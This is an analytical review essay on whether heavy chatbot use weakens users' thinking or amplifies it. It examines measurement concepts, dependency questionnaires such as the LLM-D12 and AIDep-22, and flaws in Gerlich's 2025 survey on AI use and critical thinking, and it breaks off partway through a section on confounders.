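# Is heavy reliance on AI chatbots a dependency or an intelligence amplifier, and how can the two be told apart?

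## What dependency and amplification mean, and which scores separate them

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft letters, summarise reading, write software and work through homework, and some now use them for almost any mental task a chatbot can handle. *Reliance* means regularly using a chatbot for a task, whether the habit does good or harm. Some people think heavy reliance weakens users' thinking, others think it makes their thinking more powerful, and a third group thinks the effect depends on how a person uses the chatbot.

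The argument that chatbots create dependency is that skills weaken without practice, or never form, and someone who hands the hard part of a task to a chatbot gets less practice. The finished work may look as good as ever, so neither the user nor a teacher notices the loss. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers and calls this pattern an "efficiency-atrophy paradox", in which digital tools improve performance in the short term, possibly at the expense of what people can later do unassisted. For chatbots this is still mostly a hypothesis. The review was designed to look only for harms, and it did not grade the quality of the studies. Of the 584 empirical papers it included, 21 dealt with AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review also cites earlier work in which the overall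 effect of digital media on mental performance was often trivial.

People who see chatbots as an amplifier judge intelligence by what a person can get done with the tools they have. People have long used writing, diagrams and tables of logarithms to think, and few people think less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet. On this view, if someone with a chatbot can reliably solve problems they couldn't solve before, their working intelligence has grown, and testing them without it puts them in a situation they will seldom face.

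The third camp points out that one student may ask a chatbot to explain a proof, while another may ask it to write the proof to hand in. *Outsourcing cognition*, an article on the psychological costs of AI, sorts uses along these lines. Assistive use supports thinking without interfering with it, as a reminder app does. Substitutive use replaces some of the thinking, as predictive search does. Disruptive use also replaces some of it, and encourages a passivity in which people lose control over their own thinking. The scheme is sensible, but it defines disruptive use partly by its result, so an observer has to find out what a habit has done to a person before calling it disruptive. Even if the kind of use determines whether reliance is dependency or amplification, observers still need to measure its effects.

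Someone who relies heavily on a chatbot can do better work with it now, as the amplifier argument claims, and still be less able to work without it later, as the dependency argument claims. This makes it less obvious what to measure.

### Where the "intelligence amplifier" comes from

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" is about seventy years old. W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, described an amplifier as a device that takes in a little of something and puts out a lot of it. Most amplifiers draw their output from a reservoir, and the input only controls the flow. A crane driver moves the control handle, but coal or electricity supplies all the power that lifts the load. Ashby's simplest example is a small boy who "lifts" heavy weights by having his strong and obliging father do it.

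Ashby thought there were two correct ways to look at a crane. The engineer who designs it sees no amplification, only power from another source, while the man who runs the quay sees real amplification, because without the crane the ships load slowly or not at all.

He then applied the idea to the mind. He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selection, such as picking the right number out of all numbers or the right word out of all words, and that intelligence tests mostly score how well people select. Selection can be amplified, just as lifting power can. Suppose someone must keep a water bath at a set temperature for a year, which takes 36,500 corrections, each a choice between raising and lowering the temperature. If building a thermostat takes the equivalent of 1,000 such choices, whoever builds it gets about 36 correct selections for every one they make. Ashby concluded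 that if intellectual power is the power to select well, then people can amplify it too. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an annotated bibliography, lists his essay "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" from the same year.

Six years later, Douglas Engelbart turned the idea into a research programme. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, proposed to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, chiefly by giving each person the minute-by-minute services of a computer with a screen. His group at first used "intelligence amplifier" as a joke and rejected it because they thought nobody was going to make people more intelligent. They accepted the term after deciding that the amplified intelligence would belong to the whole system of a person together with the language, artifacts and methods that person is trained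 in. Engelbart wrote that the term did not imply any increase in native intelligence.

Engelbart's definition complicates this dispute because people can have their intelligence amplified by a computer even if, with it switched off, they are no cleverer than before, or somewhat less clever. Ashby's crane driver raises the same difficulty, since watching the crane doesn't show whether years in the cab have weakened the driver's arms.

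Engelbart's group tied a pencil to a brick and copied out a passage with it, in order to "de-augment" the writer. The writing was slower, larger and less precise, and the writer's arm tired. The demonstration shows how much it helps to have a pencil that is easy to handle, but it can't show that pencils make people dependent, because the brick would hamper someone who had never held a pencil just as badly. For the same reason, a study in which people do worse once the chatbot is gone doesn't by itself show that they had become dependent on it.

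### Three senses of "dependency"

In everyday speech, to depend on something is to rely on it, as people depend on electricity or the bus. This sense of the word doesn't imply harm.

In the functional sense, a person depends on a tool if they do the task worse without it. Someone short-sighted depends on glasses to read a road sign, but the glasses didn't cause the short sight. A driver who once knew the city and can no longer cross it without satellite navigation may have lost some of that knowledge by using the device. Only the driver's case supports the claim that a tool weakens people.

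Clinicians use "dependence" in another sense, to mean that a person has lost control over a habit. For example, the person tries to cut down and fails, feels distress when they have to go without, or carries on despite evident harm. Someone could be dependent in this sense without losing any skills, and someone whose use is calm and moderate could still lose a skill.

A workable definition has to leave out the everyday sense and keep the harmful part of the other two. *Dependency* here means reliance that leaves a person less able or less willing to do a task without the chatbot, or reliance that the person cannot control. A *dependency score* is a person's total on a questionnaire about their own reliance on AI, and it may not reflect dependency in this sense.

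### Effects with a tool and effects of it

Dependency and amplification both involve what psychologists call *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to something outside the head, such as a notebook, a calculator or a chatbot. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the standard definition, which covers any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. Its examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone to announce an appointment.

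Offloading can greatly improve performance on a task, but it can also weaken memory of the material. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* summarises research in which external reminders can cut errors in remembering to do things later to a tenth or less. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 people copy patterns, which they could either memorise or keep looking back at. When the experimenters made looking back harder, participants did it less and copied less well, but they remembered the patterns more accurately in an unexpected memory test. A second experiment with another 172 people confirmed the finding. A study that scored only copying would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about offloading from one that scored only memory. The experiments tested memory for particular patterns over a short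 session, so they don't show that offloading made participants worse at remembering in general.

Educational researchers drew the matching distinction for computers well before chatbots existed. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, separated performance during an intellectual partnership with a computer from the lasting effects of that partnership. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, developed the version that later writers cite. Effects *with* a technology occur while people work in partnership with it, and effects *of* a technology show up afterwards, when they work away from it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who may keep better time while a metronome ticks, or may have come to keep better time without one.

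Salomon and colleagues also left open whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine. The joint-system view stresses how well the two perform together, while the individual view stresses the residue left in the person, which matters more to educators. They argued that both kinds of effect depend on the user's "mindful engagement", which puts them near today's third camp. The main change since 1991 is that Salomon and colleagues had in mind a residue of educational value, whereas the fear about chatbots is that the residue is negative.

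### Five scores

To turn the distinction into numbers, a study needs five scores on the same kind of task:

- how well people do unaided, before they begin using the AI;
- how well they do with the AI (*assisted performance*);
- how well they do unaided after a period of using it (*unaided performance*, afterwards);
- how well comparable people do unaided at that same later time, having never had the AI (the control group);
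- how well the AI does alone.

Three differences between scores matter here. The *assisted gain*, an effect with the technology, is assisted performance minus the control group's performance. The *lasting effect*, an effect of the technology, is unaided performance afterwards minus the control group's. *Synergy* is assisted performance minus the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Engelbart used "synergism" more loosely, for a joint effect greater than the sum of separate ones.

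In an invented example, a university randomly divides students in a statistics course into two groups. Both average 60 out of 100 on a first test. One group uses a chatbot all term and the other has none, and at the end everyone sits tests of equal difficulty.

| Score | Marks (invented) |
|---|---|
| Unaided, before | 60 |
| Assisted | 85 |
| Unaided, afterwards | 58 |
| Unaided, afterwards, in the control group | 66 |
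| AI alone | 90 |

The assisted gain is 85 − 66 = 19. The lasting effect is 58 − 66 = −8. Synergy is measured against the AI alone, which does better than the student alone, so it is 85 − 90 = −5.

The conclusion depends on which of these numbers a study reports. A company selling the chatbot could truthfully say that students using it scored 19 marks higher. A researcher who tested the same students before and after, with no control group, would find a loss of only 2 marks and might call it noise. But the control group gained 6 marks over the term, so the chatbot users ended up 8 marks below where they would otherwise have been. Failing to learn is arguably different from becoming dependent, and for some purposes it matters whether someone lost a skill, as an experienced doctor might, or never acquired it, as a student might. Still, the chatbot left these students less able to work alone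 than they would have been without it.

When these students lose the chatbot, their marks drop from 85 to 58, but treating the whole drop as dependency would overstate it. Of the 27 marks lost, 19 are the help that has gone away, which anyone would miss, as with Engelbart's pencil. Only the other 8 are harm. In general, the drop on removal equals the assisted gain minus the lasting effect, so a very useful tool that did no damage would still produce a large drop.

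The verdicts in the dispute correspond to patterns in the first two quantities:

| Verdict | Assisted gain | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier, in the full sense | Positive | Positive |
| Neutral tool | Positive | About zero |
| Dependency | Usually positive, but may be zero or negative | Negative |

The invented students fall in the bottom row. Engelbart would have called the middle row amplification too, and that usage is fine as long as nobody takes it to mean that the user has become more capable without the AI. Someone might also accept a negative lasting effect in exchange for a large assisted gain if the AI will always be available. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether it is fair to test people without the AI.

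Synergy measures whether the person adds anything to what the AI can do alone. The students' synergy of −5 means they would have got better marks by handing in the chatbot's answers unchanged, presumably because they overruled it when it was right or made its answers worse by editing them. When the AI is much better than the person, assisted gain is often positive while synergy is negative, so people who cite the gain as proof of a powerful partnership may only be showing that the AI is good.

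The five scores measure ability, so they miss loss of control and people who could still write the letter alone but no longer will. To detect these, a study would also have to observe what people choose to do when the chatbot is optional, or ask them to go without it for a while.

To compare scores from different tests, researchers generally convert them to a common unit, the *standard deviation* (SD), which measures how spread out a group's scores are. If marks in the statistics course have an SD of 16, a lasting effect of −8 marks is −0.5 SD. If the marks follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 31st percentile.

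### The precedent of school calculators

Before chatbots, schools had this argument about pocket calculators. The calculator studies remain useful because researchers tested pupils both with and without the device. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 53 studies from 1984 to mid-2000. It updates a similar analysis that Hembree made in 1984.

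Pupils who had learned with calculators and could use them in the test showed an assisted gain, as their operational skills and problem solving improved significantly in all grades and at all ability levels. Without calculators in the test, the results were more mixed but showed no harm. Problem solving improved in all grades. Paper-and-pencil skills improved among low-ability pupils in all grades and among average pupils in high school. Operational skills did not change among average pupils up to grade 8 or among high-ability pupils in any grade. In the table's terms, school calculators ranged from neutral tool to amplifier.

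The result is evidence against the view that offloading a skill must erode it, but it is unclear how far it applies to chatbots. These pupils used calculators in ordinary mathematics lessons, with a teacher who continued to teach the subject. They also still had to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can take over reading the problem, choosing the method and explaining the answer as well. Ellington found too few data for a statistically significant result on whether pupils retained their skills, and too few for any analysis of whether skills transferred to new settings.

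### What a correlation can and cannot show

Few studies of chatbot users have collected all five scores. It is much easier to ask many people how heavily they rely on AI, give them a test, and calculate the *correlation* between the two, written *r*. This number runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two move together. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls by a constant amount for each one-point rise in the other. The square of *r* is the share of variance the two have in common, so a correlation of −0.3 between dependency scores and exam marks would mean that they share 9% of their variance, with the other 91% related to other factors.

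Even a strong correlation does not establish what caused it. A *confounder* is a third factor that influences both measures. Younger people, for example, might use chatbots more and also do worse on a reasoning test because they have had less schooling. Chatbot use would then correlate with low scores even if it had no effect on them. *Reverse causation* means that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, as it would if students turned to a chatbot because they found a course hard. Žnidarič and colleagues describe both problems in the older research on screens and smartphones, where many of the links with poor cognition vary with social and economic circumstances and most of the smartphone studies cannot establish the direction of causation. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the confounders they have measured. Random assignment, as in the invented statistics course, deals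 with both problems because chance, rather than age or ability, decides who gets the chatbot. A survey that correlates reliance with test results typically has only one of the five scores, unaided performance after some unknown amount of use, and no group that shows how the same people would have done without the chatbot.

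## Questionnaires that measure dependency on chatbots

Researchers calculate a dependency score by asking people how strongly they agree with statements about themselves and AI, then adding up the answers. The meaning of a high score depends on which statements the researchers kept and which they discarded while developing the questionnaire.

### Building the LLM-D12

In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) set out to measure dependency on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They drafted 26 statements on four themes: feeling understood by the chatbot, treating it as a companion, getting more work done with it, and relying on it for decisions. They then asked 526 adults in the UK, whose average age was 28, to rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"), thinking of the chatbot they used most. The participants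 used chatbots often, rating their own frequency of use at an average of 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers first checked each statement separately. If a statement measures dependency, people whose other answers suggest greater dependency should tend to agree with it more. Seven of the 26 statements failed this check, which left 19.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements that people tend to answer alike. Each group is a *factor*, and a statement's *loading*, usually between 0 and 1, shows how closely it goes with its group. The researchers split their respondents at random into two halves of 263, looked for factors in one half, and tested whether the pattern held in the other. Two factors fitted the answers poorly at first, but acceptably after the researchers removed another seven statements. The pattern held in the other half.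 A model with a single factor fitted much worse.

The 12 remaining statements form two subscales of six. The instrumental subscale measures reliance on the chatbot for decisions and tasks, with items such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" and "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making." The relationship subscale measures reliance on the chatbot for company, with items such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion." Each subscale runs from 6 to 36 points, and the total from 12 to 72. One item, about using the chatbot solely as a tool, is reverse-scored, so strong agreement adds 1 point instead of 6. The scoring instructions give no cut-off above which a person counts as dependent.

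Both subscales are reliable in the sense that people answer the items within each one consistently. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, normally lies between 0 and 1. It was 0.84 for the instrumental subscale and 0.91 for the relationship subscale. A high alpha suggests little random error in the scores, but it can't show what the items have in common. Alpha also rises when items repeat each other. Two of the relationship items begin with the same words, "It helps me feel less alone", and those two had the highest loadings.

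The two-part structure seems to hold across languages. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) reports the same two dimensions in Spanish, although answers to some relationship items differed between languages.

Yankouskaya and colleagues also gave their respondents several established questionnaires, including one on *need for cognition*, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking. People with high instrumental dependency scores reported only slightly less enjoyment of thinking, though the difference should be large if this dependency were mainly a matter of avoiding thought. With the other measures held constant, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition scored only 0.09 standard deviations lower on instrumental dependency, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.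 Acceptance of AI (0.37), internet addiction scores (0.31) and trust in the chatbot (0.18) were all better predictors, so the instrumental score partly reflects how much a person likes and trusts AI. The need-for-cognition result is little evidence of how well high scorers think, because the questionnaire relies on self-report and asks about enjoyment, not skill.

### What the researchers dropped

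All seven statements that failed the first check were reverse-worded, meaning that agreeing with them indicated independence. They included statements about being equally certain without the chatbot, spending only as much time on it as planned, and performing the same without it. The draft's only other reverse-worded statement, about using the chatbot solely as a tool, passed.

Reverse-worded items often work poorly in questionnaires. Some people skim, and some tend to agree with any statement, so they agree both that they feel less confident without the chatbot and that their confidence would be unchanged. Another possibility is that people's sense of how well they would perform without a chatbot has little to do with how attached to it they feel. The data can't separate the two explanations, but when nearly all the reverse-worded items fail and no others do, the wording is the more likely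 explanation.

This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Yankouskaya and colleagues note that many of the discarded statements, such as the one about time, resemble symptoms of internet or social media addiction. They take the poor results for these statements as a sign that LLM dependency is a different phenomenon. But if the statement about time failed because of its wording, the result doesn't show whether people lose control of their chatbot use. A fair test would have included the same content worded in both directions.

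The loss of the performance item matters more for telling dependency from amplification, because that item came closest to measuring functional dependency. Even so, it would have been ambiguous, since someone who performs worse without a chatbot may only be missing its help. The final questionnaire has items on confidence and unease in the chatbot's absence, but none on performance.

The researchers removed seven statements in the second round, and several of them sound like amplification, including those about feeling empowered by the chatbot, having an additional brain, and improved work. The empowerment statement had a loading of 0.74 and the additional-brain statement 0.67, both higher than the 0.58 at that stage for a statement they kept, about feeling uneasy when deciding without the chatbot. They removed the amplification items because answers to them overlapped with answers to certain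 other items in ways that two factors couldn't account for.

The paper's table gives the size of each item's loading but not the factor it loaded on. The amplification items probably belonged to the instrumental factor. Answers about the additional brain had some leftover overlap with answers about the chatbot as a "go-to", and answers about improved work overlapped with answers about finding tasks more rewarding. Both of those partner items ended up in the instrumental subscale. If the amplification items did belong to the same factor, the people who felt empowered by a chatbot were largely the same people who felt uneasy without one.

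Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that the item about an additional brain might partly reflect a third factor. One of their statistical tests pointed to three factors, but a three-factor version didn't fit well either. Perhaps a questionnaire with more such items could separate a sense of amplification from a sense of dependency.

### How an amplified user would score

Take an invented planner who makes clearly better decisions with a chatbot and whose unaided judgement is as good as it ever was. By the definitions used here, this person relies heavily on AI and is not dependent. Honest answers to the six instrumental items might look like this:

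| Item, in brief | Answer (invented) | Why the planner answers this way |
|---|---|---|
| It is the "go-to" for help with decisions | 6 | The help is good |
| Turns to it even when able to decide alone | 6 | It saves effort |
| Finds tasks more rewarding with it | 5 | The results are better |
| Feels less confident deciding without it | 5 | Decisions without it really are worse |
| Feels somewhat uneasy deciding without it | 4 | The same reason |
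| Loses track of time while using it | 2 | Sessions are short |

The planner scores 28 out of 36. The study's respondents, who were already heavy users, averaged about 21, so the planner is roughly one standard deviation above the mean.

The items on confidence and unease look most like dependency, but the planner agrees with them only because the chatbot's help is good. No item in the questionnaire distinguishes this from lost skill. The questionnaire could also make the opposite error and give a low score to a student whose writing has deteriorated. If the student has seen only the AI-polished versions and thinks the skill is intact, they could truthfully report feeling perfectly confident without AI.

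Yankouskaya and colleagues write that their scale doesn't assume dependency is inherently negative, and that high reliance may be harmless until it causes problems in a particular setting. Yet they also define instrumental dependency as a form of "overreliance", which implies that the reliance is excessive. A reader who sees only the word "dependency" in a later study's abstract is likely to assume it means excessive reliance.

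### Three other scales

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale instead measures signs of addiction. Its 11 items follow the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, according to Yankouskaya and colleagues. They cover preoccupation with ChatGPT, distress without it, needing more of it over time, loss of control, conflict with other parts of life and use to change one's mood. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a psychiatric review by Vasiliu (2026), reports that when the scale was tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, people who used ChatGPT for longer or were more depressed had higher scores. The invented planner would score lower on this scale, since someone can value a chatbot highly without craving it or failing to cut down.

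The scale therefore complements the LLM-D12, which largely leaves out loss of control. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) describes this omission as a deliberate limit of the LLM-D12, which measures functional reliance and emotional attachment, not clinical addiction.

In a master's thesis, *Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, Goh (2025) developed the Generative AI Dependency Scale through six studies with 1,223 people in the United States and Singapore. Its three parts measure cognitive preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. People who took it twice got similar scores both times (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Higher scores went with more procrastination and loneliness, lower critical thinking and other problems. But because the score includes negative consequences, a person who blames AI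 for some difficulty in life counts as more dependent for that reason alone.

The AIDep-22, a scale for students, is the longest of the three. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, wrote 26 items, cut four on the advice of five experts, and tested the remaining 22 on two samples of 400 students at one university in south-west China. The items fall into four groups: emotional dependence, functional dependence, cognitive dependence and loss of control. Students rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5, and an average of 3.5 or more counts as high dependence. Wu and colleagues chose the score bands to make results easier to interpret and didn't check them against any outcome, so a high score shows only that a student tended to agree with the items.

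The four groups of items were only loosely related. Correlations between them ranged from 0.21 to 0.26, so any two share between 4% and 7% of their variance. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total, because two students with the same total may have quite different problems, or one may have a problem and the other none. One item reads "I can no longer manage complex academic tasks without the assistance of AI", and another describes being able to work without AI but unable to resist using it. Agreeing with either adds to the score, although the first describes a loss of ability and the second a loss of control. Some items describe neither. Students also gain points for finding it pleasant to interact with AI and for relying on it to improve their learning efficiency, and a student who was learning well with a chatbot might agree with both.

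Wu and colleagues also found that students with higher dependency scores had less confidence in their academic abilities (r = −0.46). This is partly to be expected, since one of the 22 items is about feeling inadequate in one's studies without AI. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* (Alqahtani, 2026) found the opposite among 227 students in Riyadh, using nine items adapted from the AIDep-22 and a different questionnaire on academic confidence. More dependent students were more confident, by 0.25 standard deviations for each standard deviation of dependency, after adjustment for hours of AI use, age, gender, year and field of study.

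Alqahtani suggests that finishing work with AI may make students feel capable, regardless of what they could do alone. That is plausible, and would be worrying if true. But the result could also reflect how the questionnaire was worded. All nine dependency items ran in the same direction, as did the five on confidence, so students who tend to agree with everything would have scored high on both. The reversal could also come from differences between the two studies in country, items and recruitment; Alqahtani found volunteers through QR codes on university notice boards. Whatever the reason for the reversal, a dependency score is a poor guide to how capable students feel, and neither study tested their actual ability.

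### Items that assume the answer

One item on the AIDep-22 reads "After using AI, my ability to independently analyze and solve problems has declined." Another describes becoming less inclined to think independently after long use. Alqahtani's shorter version has an item about weakened critical thinking. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* also closely links the negative consequences of depending on generative AI to critical thinking, creativity and decision-making.

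Such items are reasonable for finding students who are worried about themselves. They are a problem when a researcher correlates the total score with critical thinking, because the score already includes students' beliefs about whether AI has weakened their thinking. Suppose two students use AI in the same way and both answer 3 on 20 of the 22 items. One has always been weak at analysing arguments, blames AI for it, and answers 5 on the two items about declining thinking. The other is good at analysing arguments and answers 1 on both. Their dependency scores are 70 and 62. The "more dependent" student would then do worse on a critical-thinking test, even though AI had no effect on either student.

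The two circular items matter more when they make up a larger part of the score. Suppose their sum correlates at −0.3 with a critical-thinking test, and the other items have no relation to the test. The correlation between the whole score and the test is then −0.3 times the ratio of the standard deviation of the two items' sum to that of the whole score. If all the items vary equally, the reliabilities that Wu and colleagues report imply a ratio of about 0.16 for the full AIDep-22 and about 0.44 for its five-item cognitive subscale, which gives correlations of about −0.05 and −0.13. So the two items can't produce a strong correlation with a scored test by themselves, but they can produce a good part of a weak one, especially when a researcher uses only the subscale that seems most relevant.

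The problem is worse if the measure of critical thinking is also a questionnaire. Respondents' opinion that their thinking has got worse then affects both scores, and the correlation may show little more than that people answer consistently. Researchers can deal with circular items fairly easily by reporting the correlation both with and without them. The LLM-D12 doesn't need this correction, because none of its 12 items is about a decline in the respondent's own thinking.

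### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Several of these scales borrow the criteria or language of addiction, which some researchers think is a mistake. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, which studies of chatbots haven't provided. They see the idea of chatbot addiction as one of many panics about new technology, and warn that it could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

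A questionnaire can pass the usual validation tests and still label ordinary behavior an addiction. An earlier satirical paper, *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2021), reworded items from well-known scales of social media addiction to be about spending time with friends in person. In a validation study of 807 people, the questionnaire had stable factors and consistent scores on a retest. By the classification rules that social media researchers use, 69% of the participants were addicted to their friends. Statements about missing something, thinking about it often and feeling better with it apply to anything people value, so an acceptable alpha and a clear factor structure don't show that a chatbot scale measures a disorder.

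In a review, Vasiliu accepts much of this criticism. The review treats problematic chatbot use as a possible spectrum of behaviour, not an established disorder, and warns of "conceptual tautology", in which researchers infer an addiction from items they modelled on addiction. But Vasiliu thinks clinicians should watch for people who lose control, suffer distress or stop functioning well, and describes one such patient. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on an idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly figures and exclude romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days.

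The case is evidence of harm, and it is more informative than a questionnaire score because it includes what happened when the man's use changed. But it covers only one man, who was already infatuated with his idol, and has no comparison group. The harm also came from a romantic attachment, which has little in common with using a chatbot to write reports.

The surveys in Vasiliu's review cover more people but are harder to interpret. Among 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, about a third showed what the researchers classed as addictive patterns, and 65.8% reported that they had tried to cut down and failed. If the students' reports are accurate, the second figure is directly relevant to whether they can control their use. In a large study of Chinese adolescents, the share classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24% over a semester. Anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but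 not the other way around. At least in that group, dependency and distress seem to be correlated because unhappy teenagers turn to chatbots.

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. They found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" in overlapping ways, sometimes without defining them, and that the questionnaires often didn't match the definitions given. Dagnino and colleagues therefore regrouped the studies by what they had measured: compulsive use, overreliance for mental work, or emotional dependence. For overreliance, they report converging evidence that skills erode and that people do worse when AI is unavailable. That is a more serious claim than a dependency score can support, but most of the 37 studies surveyed people only once, which can't show erosion.

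Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues seem right that nobody has shown ChatGPT addiction to be a disorder. But their objection is about control and distress, and it doesn't settle whether relying on chatbots affects people's skills.

### How well people report their own use

People are also bad at reporting how much they use AI, though this is a simpler question than how they feel about it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 comparisons of self-reported and device-recorded use of phones, social media and other digital media. The average correlation was 0.38, so self-reports and records shared only about 14% of their variance. Scales of "problematic" use correlated even less with recorded use, at about 0.25, or 6% of the variance.

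The comparisons predate ChatGPT, and people may find chatbot use easier or harder to estimate than time on a phone. They often use chatbots in short bursts, and may not count the AI summary at the top of a search page or the writing assistant in their email. Wu and colleagues found that dependency scores were only weakly related to the time students said they spent with AI (r = 0.12) and much more strongly related to the variety of things they used it for (r = 0.48), but both figures also come from self-reports.

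If people misjudge their use at random, the errors make correlations look weaker than they are. If certain kinds of people tend to overestimate or underestimate it, the errors can create a correlation. For instance, students who feel guilty about a bad mark may remember using ChatGPT more than they did, and students who are doing well may play it down. Researchers can avoid much of this by asking participants to share their chat histories, which record when people used the chatbot and what they asked it to do. A history can show that a student asked for a finished essay rather than comments on a draft, but not whether the student could have written the essay alone.

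## Two 2025 surveys that linked AI use to weaker critical thinking

The press reported two surveys from early 2025 as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. Both relied on people's reports about their own thinking rather than on a scored test.

### What Gerlich asked

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, analysed answers from 666 people in the UK recruited through social media posts. Almost half had doctorates and 22% were in top management, so the sample was far from typical of the country.

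The questionnaire had 23 questions: five on background, five on AI use, five on cognitive offloading and eight on critical thinking. People answered most of them on a scale from 1 to 6. In all eight critical-thinking questions in the appendix, people rated themselves, for example on how often they evaluate their sources, how confident they are that they can spot fake news, and how often they reflect on their own biases. None of these questions has a right answer, so the questionnaire didn't test critical thinking. Yet Gerlich describes them as partly "self-reported" and partly "assessed", and as drawing on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a standard test with 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 that require written answers. The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* wrongly reported that frequent users had done worse on the Halpern test.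 The mistake is understandable, because Gerlich's discussion also presents the scores as coming from assessments like Halpern's.

Four of the eight questions are about AI itself, such as how often people question the motives behind information from AI tools. Someone who distrusts AI will probably use it less and question it more. That would produce a negative correlation between AI use and "critical thinking" even if people who trust AI and people who distrust it reason equally well.

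The other questions have little to do with chatbots. The main question on AI use gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples. The offloading questions are about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, and one is only about whether finding information has become faster. Someone who has never used ChatGPT could therefore score high on both scales.

### Two sets of correlations

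Gerlich reports the main correlations twice, first in a matrix and then in a summary table, and the two don't match.

| Pair of measures | Matrix | Summary table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Gerlich doesn't explain the difference, which is too large to come from rounding. AI use and critical thinking share 24% of their variance according to the matrix and 46% according to the summary table. In the text, Gerlich gives −0.494 as the correlation between AI use and a variable called "Evaluate_Sources", apparently the single question about evaluating sources. The matrix may therefore use one question where the summary table uses all eight. That could explain why correlations with critical thinking are weaker in the matrix, since one answer is a noisier measure than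 eight, but not why the correlation between AI use and offloading is higher there.

The correlation of 0.89 between AI use and offloading is also very high for two supposedly different things. The questions about them probably measured mostly the same thing, perhaps how much people use digital technology in general.

Gerlich also ran a regression, which estimates how each of several factors relates to critical thinking while holding the others constant. AI use had a negative coefficient (−1.76), but relying on AI for decisions had a positive one (1.05), which is the opposite of what the dependency argument implies. Gerlich doesn't discuss this. The two survey questions may overlap so much that the regression can't reliably separate them.

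A third analysis used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The model accounted for 37% of the variance in critical thinking, but only 12% in cross-validation, which tests the model on people whose data weren't used to fit it. The 12% figure better indicates how well these answers would predict critical thinking in other people.

### The corrected table

The original paper also printed the same table twice, once as the results for critical thinking and once as the results for "deep thinking activities", a single question about how often people do things like reading books or debating. The table was an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups such as graduates and non-graduates differ on average. In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), with a new table for deep thinking activities and a statement that the scientific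 conclusions were unaffected.

The education figures in the new table are still identical to those for critical thinking, which is very unlikely for two different outcomes. Both tables list a sum of squares (the variation associated with education) of 1,053.71, leftover variation of 164.87, and an F value (the statistic for testing group differences) of 1,401.81.

The education figures probably describe deep thinking activities, and the table labelled as critical thinking probably contains the wrong data. Gerlich lists how many people gave each answer to the question on deep thinking activities, and the total variation in those answers works out to about 1,264. In the corrected table, the analyses by age, occupation and education add up to similar totals of 1,266, 1,264 and 1,219. If the education figures did describe critical thinking, education would account for roughly 80% of the variation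 in people's scores, whereas its correlation with critical thinking (0.34) implies about 12%.

The critical-thinking table has no row for AI use either, although Gerlich cites it as showing that heavier users score lower. The correlations may still be right, but they are now the main evidence for that claim, and there are two versions of them.

### Education and age as confounders

People with more education used AI less and rated their critical thinking higher, so education could explain part of the link between AI use and weaker critical thinking. Researchers can check this with a *partial correlation*, which is the correlation that remains between two measures after removing what each shares with a third. They predict AI use and critical thinking from education, then check whether people who use more AI than predicted also rate their critical thinking lower than predicted.

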